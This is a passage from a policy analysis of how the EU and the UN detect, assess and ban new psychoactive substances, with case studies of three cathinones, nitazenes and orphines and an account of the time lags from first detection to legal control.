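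The EMCDDA wanted assessments to be "systematic, reproducible and transparent". Expert judgement makes reproducibility hard to achieve, because another group of experts could weigh the same file differently. The EUDA could find out how often this happens by occasionally giving the same file to two separate panels.

### How the WHO committee deals with gaps

WHO's expert committee relies on similar evidence, but it can delay a decision by postponing its opinion or keeping a drug under surveillance. The EU's Scientific Committee can only report its answers and how uncertain they are, and the Commission makes the decision.

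The two systems can treat similar evidence very differently. The WHO committee left the widespread cathinone N-ethylheptedrone under surveillance in October 2024, and a year later the Commission banned 4-BMC, a cathinone not linked to any confirmed poisoning. The stricter legal test of the 1971 convention partly explains this. The WHO committee has been more willing to act on limited evidence with opioids such as N-desethyl etonitazene, which fall under the 1961 convention. That difference is also scientifically reasonable, because inference from related drugs is more reliable for opioids than for most other groups.

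Asking for more evidence can delay control of a drug by years. The WHO committee postponed its decision on 3-MMC in 2016, and international control came only in 2023, a year after the EU ban, according to the EUDA's *Precursor assessment report of 3′-methylpropiophenone* (2026). A postponement is useful only if somebody then does the missing studies, which the committee can't order.

### Three cathinones in May 2025

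The EUDA submitted its initial reports on 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC on 4 April 2025. The Commission asked for risk assessments on 15 April and received them on 27 May, the last day allowed. These dates come from the Commission's explanatory memorandum in the Council of the European Union's *Delegierte Richtlinie (EU) .../... der Kommission* (2025). The initial reports contained the following evidence:

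| | 2-MMC | NEP | 4-BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powder seized or imported up to 2024 | 45.8 tonnes | 11.1 tonnes | 1.07 tonnes |
| Share of that weight in Dutch imports from India | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Deaths with confirmed exposure | 8 | 63 | 0 |
| Deaths that countries attributed at least partly to the drug | None reported | 12 | 0 |
| Non-fatal poisonings, confirmed exposure | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Poisonings, probable or suspected exposure | 43 | 32 | 3 |
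| Main drugs used for comparison | 3-MMC, mephedrone | Pentedrone, alpha-PVP | Mephedrone, 4-CMC |

The evidence was strongest for NEP. Countries reported a cause of death in 31 of the 63 deaths and said that NEP had caused or contributed to 12. If those judgements are right, NEP caused or contributed to between 12 and 44 deaths, depending on its role in the 32 with no reported cause. Deaths rose from five in 2022 to 17 in 2023 and 37 in 2024, although better testing may explain part of the increase.

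But most of this evidence came from one country. According to the EUDA, Hungary reported 49 of the deaths and 7,323 of the 7,391 biological samples containing NEP. Its deaths equal 0.7% of its positive samples, compared with 21% for the other countries, which together had 14 deaths and 68 positive samples. Neither percentage measures the risk to a user, and NEP was surely not thirty times as deadly outside Hungary. Most of the Hungarian samples apparently came from people tested for drug use or for driving under the influence, whereas other countries found NEP mainly in cases of serious harm.

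There was strong evidence that 2-MMC was being supplied but only weak evidence of harm. All eight people who died had other drugs in their bodies, and no country reported how far 2-MMC had contributed to the deaths. The one patient with confirmed exposure, in Sweden in 2015, had also taken butyrylfentanyl, an opioid that could easily explain a life-threatening poisoning. The committee therefore had to rely heavily on comparisons with 3-MMC and mephedrone. The 2010 assessment of mephedrone had no formal human studies to draw on, so scientists understood that drug poorly when the EU banned it, though they have learned more since.

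The assessment of 4-BMC relied almost entirely on inference. In tests on human cells, it blocked the reuptake of dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin, and other tests showed that it can also trigger their release, as mephedrone does. These results make a stimulant effect very likely but can't show how often people come to harm. Nearly all of the tonne of 4-BMC reported in 2024 arrived in seven consignments. The other ten powder cases that year weighed 47 grams in total, according to the EUDA.

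The drug's earlier history also deserved more weight. From 2011 to 2016, countries reported 673 cases of 4-BMC powder, totalling 31 kg. The EUDA's file records one suspected poisoning from those years and no deaths. This is weak evidence of safety, because laboratories may have missed cases and sellers may have used other names. Still, the drug had circulated in Europe for several years without any confirmed serious harm, which the Commission did not discuss in its directive.

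The European Commission reached the same conclusions on all three drugs. It wrote that their availability "may be significant", that information on acute toxicity was limited, and that nobody had done the studies needed to establish whether they cause dependence. It still considered the harm to health life-threatening, largely by comparison with cathinones already under UN control, and stated in its memorandum that all three posed severe public health risks. The shared wording obscured the fact that one of the drugs had contributed to at least 12 deaths while another had no confirmed victims.

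Outsiders had little chance to object. As with earlier bans, the Commission did not invite public comments. The directive entered into force on 12 January 2026, and on 30 January the EUDA was still promising to publish the three risk assessment reports "in the coming weeks". The initial reports were public, but they don't contain the committee's conclusions or its statement of uncertainty. The EUDA could at least have published the conclusions and the statement before the deadline for Parliament and the Council to object.

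The ban mattered most in countries without national controls. Luxembourg, which had controlled neither 2-MMC nor 4-BMC, drafted an amendment adding all three drugs to its list of controlled substances (Luxembourg government's *Projet de règlement grand-ducal portant modification du règlement grand-ducal* (2026)). In the Netherlands, where the large consignments had arrived, the national group ban on cathinones was due to cover 2-MMC and 4-BMC from 1 July 2025, more than three months before the Commission's decision.

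### How sure should a government be?

The reasoning that sets a threshold for investigating a drug also works for banning one. Let *p* be the chance that a drug is dangerous, *H* the harm that a ban would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of banning it if it is harmless. On average, a ban does more good than harm when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

*H* is easy to overestimate because it includes only the harm the ban would avert, which may be much less than the drug's total harm. Suppose a dangerous drug would do 100 units of harm. A ban would prevent 40 of them, but users would switch to a substitute that does 30, so *H* is only 10. If *C* is also 10, the threshold is 50%, but mistakenly using 100 for *H* would give 9%. If the substitute did more than 40 units of harm, no probability would justify the ban.

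An EU ban changes less when countries already ban the drug themselves, so both *H* and *C* are smaller. The 20 national controls on 4-BMC therefore made a mistake in either direction matter less, but they did not necessarily justify acting on weaker evidence, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between *H* and *C*.

The calculation changes if a government can wait and learn more. Suppose that waiting would settle whether the drug is dangerous, but that a share *d* of *H* would be lost in the meantime. Banning now saves that share if the drug is dangerous, and wastes *C* if it is harmless. An immediate ban is therefore better than waiting only when

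*p* > *C* / (*C* + *d* × *H*)

If *H* is 100 and *C* is 25, the threshold for an immediate ban is 20% when waiting is impossible. It rises to 50% when the loss from waiting is a quarter of *H*. For a drug that spreads so fast that this loss is 80% of *H*, the threshold is about 24%, so the option to wait makes little difference.

New evidence rarely settles the matter, however. Suppose that *p* is 30% and that waiting costs a quarter of *H*. An immediate ban is then worth 12.5 units on average. Waiting is worth 22.5 if the answer is certain to arrive. If there is only a one-in-five chance of an answer, and the government otherwise imposes the same ban later, waiting is worth 12 units and the immediate ban is slightly better. (This assumes that a later ban also avoids a quarter of *C*.)

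Few people seemed to be taking 4-BMC in early 2025, which was a reason to wait, provided that somebody used the time to study it. But use could have risen quickly during the wait, given the tonne of powder imported the year before. None of these quantities has been measured for any real drug, so we can't use the formula to decide who was right, only to identify which facts the two sides would need to argue about.

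### Precaution and its critics

Supporters of early bans point out that proof of harm usually comes from injuries and deaths. Their argument is strongest for potent opioids, where a delay of a few months can lead to many deaths. Being legal may also attract users to a drug. The EUDA suggests that young people may choose these cathinones partly because they are cheap and, in some countries, legal.

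A mistaken ban also does little harm if nobody has a good use for the drug. The Commission found no recognised medical use for any of the three cathinones, and no other use except in research and as reference standards. But only 12 member states confirmed that 2-MMC and 4-BMC were not ingredients in human medicines, so the assessors' knowledge was incomplete on this point too, although they are unlikely to have overlooked a use.

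Critics object that a ban exposes people to prison for selling a substance that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Under the Framework Decision, the maximum sentence for ordinary trafficking must be at least one to three years, and for large quantities at least five to ten. Supporters can reply that EU law doesn't require countries to punish personal use, and that courts can pass lighter sentences. This only partly answers the objection, because many national laws go further than the EU requires. Milder restrictions would suit weak evidence better, but the EU procedure doesn't offer them.

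A ban can also prolong the lack of knowledge that led to it, since researchers may need licences to obtain and store a controlled drug. But a drug may go unstudied even while it is legal. The potential of 4-BMC to cause dependence was still unstudied when the EU assessed the drug, more than 13 years after it was first found in Europe. Simple licences and public money for studies would probably help research more than leaving a drug uncontrolled.

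The history of the cathinones gives critics a stronger argument. 3-MMC appeared on the market as Europe was banning mephedrone. The Netherlands controlled 3-MMC in October 2021, and large imports of 2-MMC began the following year. The country controlled 3-CMC in September 2023, and imports of 4-BMC followed in 2024. Timing alone doesn't prove that each ban caused the next wave, but the pattern fits what sellers have done elsewhere. In a report on a chemical used to make mephedrone, EUDA (2026) warned that controlling the chemical could push the market towards other cathinones that might be equally or more harmful. It said this had to be weighed against the risks of leaving the chemical uncontrolled.

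Supporters can answer that a ban still disrupts supply and that a substitute may be less harmful. 2-MMC and 4-BMC became scarcer in Europe after China controlled them in October 2015. This suggests that control in a producing country can work for years, at least until another country takes over production. It supports an EU ban less strongly, because an EU ban doesn't bind Indian manufacturers.

Finally, bans are much easier to impose than to lift. The Commission can add drugs to the EU list but has no matching power to remove them. At the UN, cannabis left the strictest schedule of the 1961 convention only in 2020, and it remains in Schedule I. The longer a ban lasts, the higher the threshold for imposing it should be. Suppose a mistaken ban does one unit of harm a year and *H* is 40. If the ban lasts 30 years, the drug must have at least a 43% chance of being dangerous to justify it. If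 the ban expires after five years, 11% is enough.

An expiry date would therefore let governments act earlier on weaker evidence. The best objection is that drugs can return after years of near absence, as 2-MMC and 4-BMC did, and an expired ban would not stop their sale. A compulsory review after five years would largely meet this objection, because the Commission could renew the ban on any drug that still seemed dangerous. The review would also give the EUDA a deadline for obtaining the studies that were missing when the drug was banned.

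## How did early warning and control cope with the nitazenes?

The case for banning a drug early on weak evidence is strongest for potent opioids, and the nitazenes have tested that case since 2019. Chemists developed these drugs as painkillers in the 1950s, but none became an approved medicine. They act on the same brain receptors as heroin and morphine. An overdose slows breathing and can stop it, although naloxone usually reverses the effect if given in time.

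Many nitazenes are dangerous mainly because the doses are so small. Lorraine Nolan, the EUDA's director, told Euronews (2026) that one gram of a new synthetic opioid is enough for several thousand lethal doses. A lethal dose is then a fraction of a milligram, too little to measure by eye. Such a small amount is unlikely to mix evenly into a batch of powder or tablets, so two tablets from the same bag can contain very different amounts. Small doses also leave little of the drug in the blood, and when nitazenes first appeared, few laboratories screened for them.

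### Isotonitazene, from 2019 to 2021

The first nitazene to spread in Europe was isotonitazene. Belgium's focal point bought a sample through a private group on the messaging service Telegram, at $400 a gram. The seller had advertised it as etonitazene, an older nitazene that was already illegal worldwide, but supplied a close relative that was not. These details come from the EMCDDA's *Isotonitazene*, the initial report on the drug. The main dates are these:

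| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | Estonian police make the earliest known European seizure |
| 1 July 2019 | The Belgian focal point receives its test purchase |
| 26 August 2019 | The EMCDDA formally notifies the network |
| 7 February 2020 | The EMCDDA issues an advisory and starts intensive monitoring |
| 3 April 2020 | Initial report |
| 29 May 2020 | Risk assessment report |
| 2 September 2020 | The Commission adopts the EU ban |
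| April 2021 | The CND votes for worldwide control |
| 3 June 2021 | Deadline for national laws under the EU ban |

Detection worked well here. The Belgians looked for new drugs online instead of waiting for a seizure, and the notification followed 56 days after the sample arrived. There was still very little of the drug around. By late March 2020, countries had reported 24 seizures, 17 of them in Estonia, totalling about 110 grams of powder. Estonia had made one seizure in April, before the notification, but the EMCDDA heard of it only afterwards. Faster reporting might have led to an earlier warning, unless the Estonian laboratory needed the Belgian measurements to recognise the drug.

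Laboratories seem to have responded slowly to the warning. A year after the notification, they still did not routinely screen for isotonitazene, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2020/1687* (2020). The agency took 165 days after the notification to issue its advisory. It had grounds to act sooner, since it knew that isotonitazene closely resembled etonitazene. But in August 2019 it had only one sample, from Belgium, and urgent messages would soon lose their effect if it sent one for every such find.

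The expert work took less than four months once intensive monitoring began, but the legal steps then took a year. WHO's expert committee recommended worldwide control in October 2020, and the CND voted for it less than two months before EU countries had to comply with the European Commission's directive. The EU procedure therefore gave Europe little or no head start over the UN, except in countries that changed their laws before the deadline.

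### One successor after another

Sellers were already trying other nitazenes before the EU banned isotonitazene. Finnish customs officers seized nasal sprays containing etazene, also called etodesnitazene, on 2 March 2020. Four weeks later, Polish police found 0.078 grams of it in a powder on its way to Germany, and this seizure was the basis for the formal notification, according to the EMCDDA's *EU Early Warning System Situation Report* (2020). By the end of October, before the EU ban had appeared in the Official Journal, the EMCDDA had counted five nitazenes on the market, including isotonitazene.

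These dates show that the EU ban can't have caused the first wave of successors. Sellers may have expected it, or reacted to national bans, or simply wanted a wider range of products. Later bans may well have influenced what they sold, but the order of events is harder to read once several governments were acting at once:

| Year | Market and harm | UN control | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
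| 2019 | Isotonitazene reaches Europe | None | None |
| 2020 | Etazene reaches Europe | None | EU bans isotonitazene |
| 2021 | First of several British deaths from N-pyrrolidino etonitazene | Isotonitazene | None |
| 2022 | Police seize a few hundred nitazene tablets in the EU | Metonitazene | British advisers propose a ban on the family |
| 2023 | Overdose outbreaks in Ireland | Etazene, protonitazene, N-pyrrolidino etonitazene | None |
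| 2024 | Deaths in England and Wales almost quadruple | Butonitazene | Britain bans 14 nitazenes; China bans 10 |
| 2025 | Deaths in Scotland more than triple | N-pyrrolidino protonitazene, N-pyrrolidino metonitazene, etonitazepipne, N-desethyl isotonitazene | Britain and China ban the family |
| 2026 | Sellers turn to orphines | N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene, N-desethyl etonitazene | China bans the orphine family; the British government and the European Commission decide to ban some orphines |

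The UN controlled twelve nitazenes in six yearly sessions. The EU used its own procedure for only one of them and relied on the UN listings for the rest. This spared the Scientific Committee a series of nearly identical assessments, but it meant the EU had to wait for UN votes. Countries first reported N-desethyl etonitazene in 2021, for example, and the CND voted on it five years later. Until then, EU countries had to rely on their own laws.

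Ireland's experience shows that slow control may cause harm and that a ban can do little at street level. In November 2023, dozens of people in Dublin overdosed within a few days on a powder sold as heroin. It contained N-pyrrolidino protonitazene. A second cluster followed in Cork in December. The Irish health service warned the public quickly, but the UN did not control the drug until March 2025.

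An earlier listing would probably not have deterred the Dublin dealers. Ireland's 2010 law on psychoactive substances already covered such sales, and people who believe they are selling heroin risk prison anyway. A listing could have made more difference to the manufacturer, who may have been able to make and export the drug legally.

### Britain's slow ban

In July 2022, Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs recommended controlling several nitazenes by name and adding a generic definition to cover variants that had not yet appeared, according to a later addendum (ACMD, 2026). The government put fourteen nitazenes in Class A, the strictest class, in March 2024. The generic ban took effect in January 2025, two and a half years after the council recommended it, and nitazene deaths rose steeply in that time.

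Part of the delay comes from British law, which requires both Houses of Parliament to debate and approve an order before the Privy Council makes it. This can take "a number of months", according to the UK government's *Government response to the ACMD's seventh addendum on orphines* (2026). The generic definition also took work, because it had to cover dangerous variants without catching medicines, and the ACMD adjusted its scope in later addenda. These reasons explain some of the thirty months but hardly all of them, given that the government agreed to a temporary ban on orphines within three weeks of the ACMD's request for urgent action in April 2026.

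It is less clear that a faster ban would have saved many lives. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 already covered potent psychoactive drugs that no other law named, so supplying nitazenes was illegal before 2024. Class A status brought heavier penalties, but many of the people who died probably didn't know they were taking a nitazene, and some dealers may not have known they were selling one.

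### Fake medicines and contaminated heroin

Nitazenes reach two very different groups. In a presentation on British deaths, Yates describes young people, often teenagers, who buy pills such as diazepam or oxycodone online, and older people who use street heroin. The younger group usually has no contact with drug treatment services and may have no tolerance to opioids.

The deaths Yates lists include those of three men aged 19 to 27 who died between October 2021 and January 2022 after taking N-pyrrolidino etonitazene. At least two had also taken benzodiazepines, which would fit fake pills containing both drugs, but they could have taken the drugs separately. The UK had left the EU Early Warning System by then, so no UK focal point reported these deaths to the EU drugs agency in Lisbon.

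Police and customs officers in the EU seized 380 tablets containing nitazenes in 2022, 23,000 in 2023 and more than 50,000 in 2024, according to the EUDA's *New health risks for Europeans in a fast-moving drug market* (2026). The rise doesn't measure how many people took the tablets, because a few large seizures can dominate such totals and the 2024 figure comes from ten countries. But some of the tablets were copies of oxycodone or diazepam, so the 2023 total gave governments reason to expect victims who had never used heroin.

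Marchandon and Latona report that nitazenes have also contaminated heroin, cocaine and ketamine, which widens the risk further. *Reducing drug harms requires all of us to act* (Shivaji, 2026) describes how Scotland's national alert system found nitazenes entering the drug supply, often without users' knowledge. People can act on such a warning only if they can tell which bag or tablet contains the drug, or have naloxone and somebody with them.

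### Did the number of deaths fall?

Officials in England and Wales registered 38 deaths involving nitazenes in 2022 and 52 in 2023, according to BBC News' *Cocaine use fuels record high in drug deaths*. The number rose to 195 in 2024 and fell to 150 in 2025, according to leafie's *Britain’s drug deaths have fallen, but thousands are still dying*.

The fall may be real, but it is difficult to date. The Office for National Statistics' *Deaths related to drug poisoning in England and Wales* mainly counts deaths by year of registration, and inquests can delay registration for a long time. Many of the deaths registered in 2025 must have happened in 2024 or earlier. The figures are also too low, because about one in five registrations in 2024 did not name any drug, according to the Scottish Drugs Forum's *Drug-related deaths in England and Wales (Oct 2025)* (2025). If nitazenes were as common in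 those deaths as in the others, the true number of nitazene deaths for 2024 was about 244.

In Scotland, by contrast, deaths involving nitazenes rose from 76 in 2024, according to the Big Issue, to 247 in 2025, more than a fifth of all its drug deaths. Adding these to the figures for England and Wales gives 271 deaths in Great Britain in 2024 and 397 in 2025, a rise of 46%. The total is rough because the two statistical offices define drug deaths differently, but that can't account for a rise of this size.

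Not all of these deaths were necessarily additional. National Records of Scotland's *Drug-related deaths in Scotland, 2025* (2026) records 116 more drug deaths in 2025 than in 2024, while deaths involving nitazenes rose by 171, so deaths without nitazenes fell by 55. Some people who died after taking a nitazene might otherwise have died after taking heroin, and better testing may also have detected nitazenes in some deaths where they would previously have been missed.

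Etonitazene played a part in 215 of the 247 Scottish deaths, although it has been under worldwide control since the 1960s. Laboratories could have had a reference standard for it, and every government already had a duty to control it. No committee needed to review it, so early warning could not have sped up its control. Sellers may have chosen etonitazene because bans on the whole nitazene family had removed the advantage of selling an unlisted nitazene, but nobody has shown this.

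The Baltic states had high death rates earlier. In 2023, toxicologists found nitazenes in about half of Estonia's drug deaths and more than a quarter of Latvia's. Both countries are small, so these shares represent dozens of deaths, and a single contaminated batch could change them noticeably. In late 2024, four years after the Commission banned isotonitazene, the drug was still in 31% of the syringes collected in Riga. The ban came within eighteen months of the drug's first European seizure but evidently did not remove it from that market, though it might have been even more common without the ban.

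There is no reliable EU-wide count of nitazene deaths. The EUDA estimates that at least 7,600 people died of overdoses in 2024, most of them with several drugs in their bodies, but many laboratories may still miss nitazenes.

### What China's bans changed

Control in producing countries could matter more than any of these measures. The parcel of isotonitazene that Swedish customs officers seized in September 2019 had come from China. China controlled ten nitazenes in 2024 and the entire family in July 2025. The ban on substances in this legal category covers production, trade, transport, storage, import and export, according to Xinhua's *China tightens control over orphine-related substances* (2026).

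The best evidence that supply then fell comes from the United States. Moens reports that nitazene findings by American forensic laboratories rose steadily from 2020 to 2024, then almost halved in 2025. Experts interviewed for the article attributed much of the decline to China's controls, though local measures may have contributed.

The family ban can't explain the whole decline, because reports in Ohio and Florida must have started falling before it took effect. Ohio's laboratories reported nitazenes 761 times in 2024 and 188 times in 2025. At the 2024 rate, there would have been about 380 reports by the end of June 2025, twice the actual total for 2025. Florida's reports fell from 190 to 85, which is also less than half a year's worth at the 2024 rate. China's 2024 controls are a plausible cause of the early decline, because the ten nitazenes they covered were among the most widely used,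 but yearly totals can't separate their effect from that of local policing or a change in users' preferences.

There is less evidence from Europe. The British deaths can't settle the question, because neither yearly total separates deaths before July 2025 from those after it. Existing stocks could also delay the effect of a ban. Nolan estimates that a kilogram would contain several million lethal doses, so dealers could keep selling long after production stopped.

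Critics expect bans of this kind to fail because sellers switch to other drugs. *We keep trying the same failed strategy to reduce overdoses* (Harris Green, 2026) describes research by David Zhu of Virginia Commonwealth University, who argues that controlling one drug leads to the spread of newer ones. The EUDA had also warned, in *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness*, that China's control of ten nitazenes might push sellers towards new variants or other opioid families.

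Sellers did turn to orphines, but in the American data for 2025 these were far from fully replacing nitazenes. Laboratory reports of orphines rose by 148 nationwide, from 17 to 165, while reports of nitazenes fell by 678 in Ohio and Florida alone. Laboratories were probably missing many orphines, as they had missed isotonitazene in 2019, so the real gap was smaller, and it could close as orphines spread. Still, for at least a year American laboratories seem to have seen fewer of these potent opioids overall, a better result than the critics' argument would lead us to expect.

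## How long does it take from first detection to legal control?

The European Commission decided to ban isotonitazene about 17 months after the first known seizure in Europe. For the orphine cychlorphine, almost 28 months passed between a seizure by Swedish police in August 2024 and the Commission's announcement of its decision on 7 December 2026. Both figures depend on the start and end dates chosen.

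### Where the clock starts and stops

The detection-to-control lag is the time from the first sample that turns out to contain a drug until a legal control on it takes effect. The start date can move earlier because countries sometimes report older finds long after a formal notification. For cychlorphine, later reports to the EUDA moved the start date from the Swedish seizure of 14 August 2024 back to June.

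The official date of first identification for the related drug spirochlorphine is even less reliable. It is based on a small Swedish seizure on 3 January 2025, but the EUDA also counts four seizures from 2024 totalling 5.57 kg, nearly all of it seized in Latvia.

Tests on hospital patients can also provide an earlier start date. *Drug trends and harm related to new psychoactive substances (NPS) in Sweden* describes the STRIDA project, which tested poisoned patients and in 2012 found 18 substances it had not seen before. The EU network was notified of 14 of them, the last in 2015, so at least one drug reached a Swedish patient about three years before its notification.

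Formal notification gives a firmer start date, but it leaves out any delay in the laboratory. The date when chemists first made or described a drug is of little use for measuring the lag. *Behavioural Effects and Naloxone Effectiveness With New Synthetic Opioids* dates etonitazene to the 1950s and its WHO review to 1960, which looks quick. Cychlorphine appears in a 1967 patent, so its lag by that measure is already 59 years, but it was probably not on the market for most of that time.

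The end of the clock is just as open to choice. It could be the first national restriction, the Commission's decision, or the day by which every member state must have changed its law. For cychlorphine, the possible answers in days are:

| Clock starts | To Sweden's first restriction (10 December 2024) | To the Commission's announced decision (7 December 2026) | To the likely deadline for national laws (September 2027) |
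|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest likely presence (June 2024) | about 180 | about 905 | about 1,175 |
| Swedish seizure (14 August 2024) | 118 | 845 | about 1,115 |
| Formal notification (24 February 2025) | −76 | 651 | about 920 |

The number is negative because Sweden restricted cychlorphine as "goods dangerous to health", a category separate from narcotics, 76 days before the rest of the network was notified. Swedish authorities evidently knew enough to legislate by early December. They may have relied on foreign reports as well as their own powder, but it is hard to see why the other countries had to wait until late February to be notified.

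### Cychlorphine, step by step

The dates below show where the 845 days went, and when the 31 people with confirmed exposure died:

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step | Deaths in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish police seize the powder | 14 August 2024 | – | – |
| Formal notification | 24 February 2025 | 194 | 1 (in August 2024, day not given) |
| Intensive monitoring | 14 March 2025 | 18 | 0 |
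| EUDA finds that the drug meets the criteria for an initial report | 13 April 2026 | 395 | 30 (up to the end of March) |
| Commission announces its decision to ban | 7 December 2026 | 238 | Not in the EUDA's count |

The longest wait by far was between intensive monitoring and the review of April 2026, and no legal deadline applied during it. The first deadline began to run on 15 April 2026, when the agency sent out its requests for information. By then, 609 of the 845 days had passed and all 31 deaths in the EUDA's count had occurred.

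An earlier ban might not have saved those 31 people. Cychlorphine was the only drug found in four of them, and some of the 31 might have taken another opioid if cychlorphine had been unavailable.

For the first few months, the EUDA had a reasonable excuse for waiting. After the death in August 2024, countries recorded no others with confirmed exposure until August 2025, and in the spring of 2025 the agency was busy with three cathinones. But there were already grounds for an initial report. Countries recorded 18 seizures of cychlorphine in 2024, including about 80 grams of solid material, and the EMCDDA had written its initial report on isotonitazene when it knew of 24 seizures and about 110 grams. The comparison isn't exact, because isotonitazene had also caused alarm in North America and the EUDA may have learned of some of the 2024 cychlorphine finds late.

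The delay is harder to defend from the autumn of 2025, when deaths became frequent. Intensive monitoring required countries to report such cases quickly, so the agency should have heard of many of them before the end of the year. If countries reported late, they are partly at fault. Either way, the wait looks odd compared with the one for 4-BMC. The Commission banned that cathinone, which had no confirmed poisonings, 252 days after intensive monitoring began, compared with 633 days for cychlorphine.

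Even if the formal procedure had started earlier, a ban might still have come too late. If the agency had opened the procedure on the day it began intensive monitoring, and every later step had taken as long as it did in 2026, the Commission would have decided in early November 2025, after some of the deaths had occurred. The deadline for national laws would have been in August 2026, after all 31 deaths. Some governments would probably have acted before the deadline, but the EU procedure would not have required them to.

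For spirochlorphine, 703 days passed between the official first seizure and the announcement. The agency placed it under intensive monitoring 304 days after notification, then reviewed it only 59 days later, on the same day as cychlorphine. With so little recorded harm from spirochlorphine, the agency might have waited much longer if cychlorphine had not appeared too.

### What still has to happen

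The ban the European Commission announced is not yet in force. Parliament and the Council still have two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans synthetic opioids tied to 30 deaths over two years* (2026). If neither objects, the directive will enter into force early in 2027 (NewsIreland.EU's *Nolan warns of ‘fast-moving threats’ as EU moves to ban new drugs*, 2026).

Based on the dates in EUDA's announcement, the national deadline for the 2025 cathinones fell 271 days after the Commission's decision. On the same timetable, the deadline for the orphines would fall in early September 2027, more than three years after the Swedish seizure.

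The UN could control both orphines before the EU does. On 4 May 2026 WHO told the EUDA that cychlorphine was not under assessment and never had been. By September both orphines were on the agenda for the October meeting, and WHO's *Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* lists a critical review report on each. If the CND votes to control them in March 2027, they could become "drugs" under EU law months before the September deadline, though states might still need time to amend their own lists.

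For part of 2026, two sets of experts were examining the same two drugs. The duplication was probably justified, since neither the EU nor the UN could be sure that the other would act. The UN also had its own evidence. By mid-May 2026, UNODC (2026) had records of 78 post-mortem cases involving cychlorphine, all from the United States and the United Kingdom, so none of them can be among the 31 deaths in the EU.

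### How cychlorphine compares with earlier drugs

The next table divides the EU procedure at the point where the agency starts gathering evidence for its first formal report, because that is when legal deadlines begin. Intervals are in days.

| | Mephedrone | Isotonitazene | 2-MMC | Cychlorphine | Spirochlorphine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample used | 22 November 2007 | 1 July 2019 | 14 March 2014 | 14 August 2024 | 3 January 2025 |
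| Sample to notification | 106 | 56 | 55 | 194 | 102 |
| Notification to start of formal procedure | 684 | about 186 | 3,949 | 415 | 365 |
| Formal procedure to EU decision | 316 | about 187 | 228 | 236 | 236 |
| Total to EU decision | 1,106 | 429 | 4,232 | 845 | 703 |
| Decision to deadline for national laws | 365 | 274 | 271 | about 271 | about 271 |
| Total to national deadline | 1,471 | 703 | 4,503 | about 1,115 | about 975 |
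| Worldwide control | 2015 | 2021 | None | Vote possible in March 2027 | Vote possible in March 2027 |

The two approximate figures for isotonitazene assume that the EMCDDA took the full five weeks the law allows for an initial report. The timeline for isotonitazene starts with the Belgian test purchase. Starting it with the Estonian seizure in April 2019 would add two or three months.

Under the current rules, the formal procedure has taken roughly 187 to 236 days for these four drugs. The wait before the procedure began has ranged from about 186 days to almost eleven years. Shortening the expert work by another few weeks would therefore make little difference to a drug like cychlorphine, but limiting how long a drug can stay under intensive monitoring without a documented review could save many months. The guidelines already call for regular reviews during intensive monitoring, so such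 a limit would mainly force the agency to explain why it was still waiting.

The total for 2-MMC is misleading because the drug almost vanished between 2018 and 2021, so there was hardly anything to ban for several of the years it covers. Counting from the start of intensive monitoring in July 2024 gives 461 days, which better measures how quickly the agency and the Commission responded to the drug's return. NEP and 4-BMC followed the same timetable as 2-MMC from the initial reports onwards, but 4-BMC had first appeared in Europe about fifteen years before the national deadline.

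The Commission's step was probably about as slow for the two orphines as for earlier drugs. If the agency and the Commission used all the time allowed, the risk assessment reports were due on 22 July 2026, 138 days before the announcement. The same interval for the cathinones was 140 days.

### Why some countries are faster

A national government can act long before the EU does, and its speed depends on the kind of law it uses. Hughes and Blidaru (2009), in *Legal Responses to New Psychoactive Substances in Europe*, compared procedures across European countries and found that controls could take effect immediately, within days or after up to a year. Existing consumer safety or medicines laws are among the quickest to use because, according to the EUDA, they need "little or no time to implement changes". Ireland's 2010 law on psychoactive substances already covered cychlorphine, so the country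 did not have to amend anything.

By spring 2026, eleven member states had some control on cychlorphine. The EUDA gives a date for eight of them:

| Country | Type of law | Date | Days after notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Drug law | 6 May 2025 | 71 |
| Lithuania | Drug law | 17 June 2025 | 113 |
| Hungary | New psychoactive substances | 25 July 2025 | 151 |
| Germany | New psychoactive substances | 9 October 2025 | 227 |
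| Italy | Drug law | 24 November 2025 | 273 |
| Poland | New psychoactive substances | 27 November 2025 | 276 |
| Finland | Drug law | 29 December 2025 | 308 |
| Estonia | Drug law | 3 February 2026 | 344 |

Some of these dates may be when the legal texts were issued rather than when they took effect. The order still suggests that a special law on new substances doesn't guarantee speed. Sweden and Lithuania used ordinary drug law and were ahead of all three countries with special laws. Sweden also had its earlier restriction in place. Estonia, which recorded 24 of the 31 deaths, came last of the eight.

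More than a year after the notification, the other sixteen member states had not controlled cychlorphine. Finding the drug within its borders seems to make a government more likely to act. Six of the eleven countries that had identified cychlorphine controlled it, compared with five of the sixteen that had not identified it. Austria, France, Greece, the Netherlands and Spain had identified it but not controlled it.

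A Dutch buyer received cychlorphine in an envelope with Greek stamps, and Norwegian customs officers traced three suspected consignments to Greece, although no laboratory had confirmed their contents. If someone in Greece was selling the drug abroad by post, a ban in the buyer's country would not make the sale a crime under Greek law. An EU listing would at least require Greece to punish trafficking in the drug.

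### What an average leaves out

There appears to be no published study that gives a median time from first detection to legal control for a large group of drugs. Hughes and Blidaru's range covers national legal procedures, which usually begin some time after detection. The dates already given allow three rough calculations:

| Level | Sample | Clock | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | The eight dated controls on cychlorphine | Notification to control | 250 days | 71–344 days |
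| EU | The five drugs in the comparison table | First sample used to EU decision | 845 days | 429–4,232 days |
| UN | The three new substances that the CND voted to control in March 2026 | First report to UNODC to vote | 5 years | 2–11 years |

These figures are not directly comparable because each row measures a different interval. The EU sample consists of well-documented cases, not a random selection, and the UN sample is very small.

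All three medians also leave out every case where control never happened. For cychlorphine, the median of 250 days covers only the eight governments that acted and whose dates are known. Among all 27 member states, the median must be more than 415 days, because fewer than half had acted when the EUDA began asking them in mid-April 2026.

An average lag based on EU-wide bans would describe fewer than 3% of the substances notified under the 2005 rules, because the EU banned only 18 of the 676. Most of the rest have no lag to measure. Some of these disappeared without doing much harm, but others may have been dangers that the system missed.

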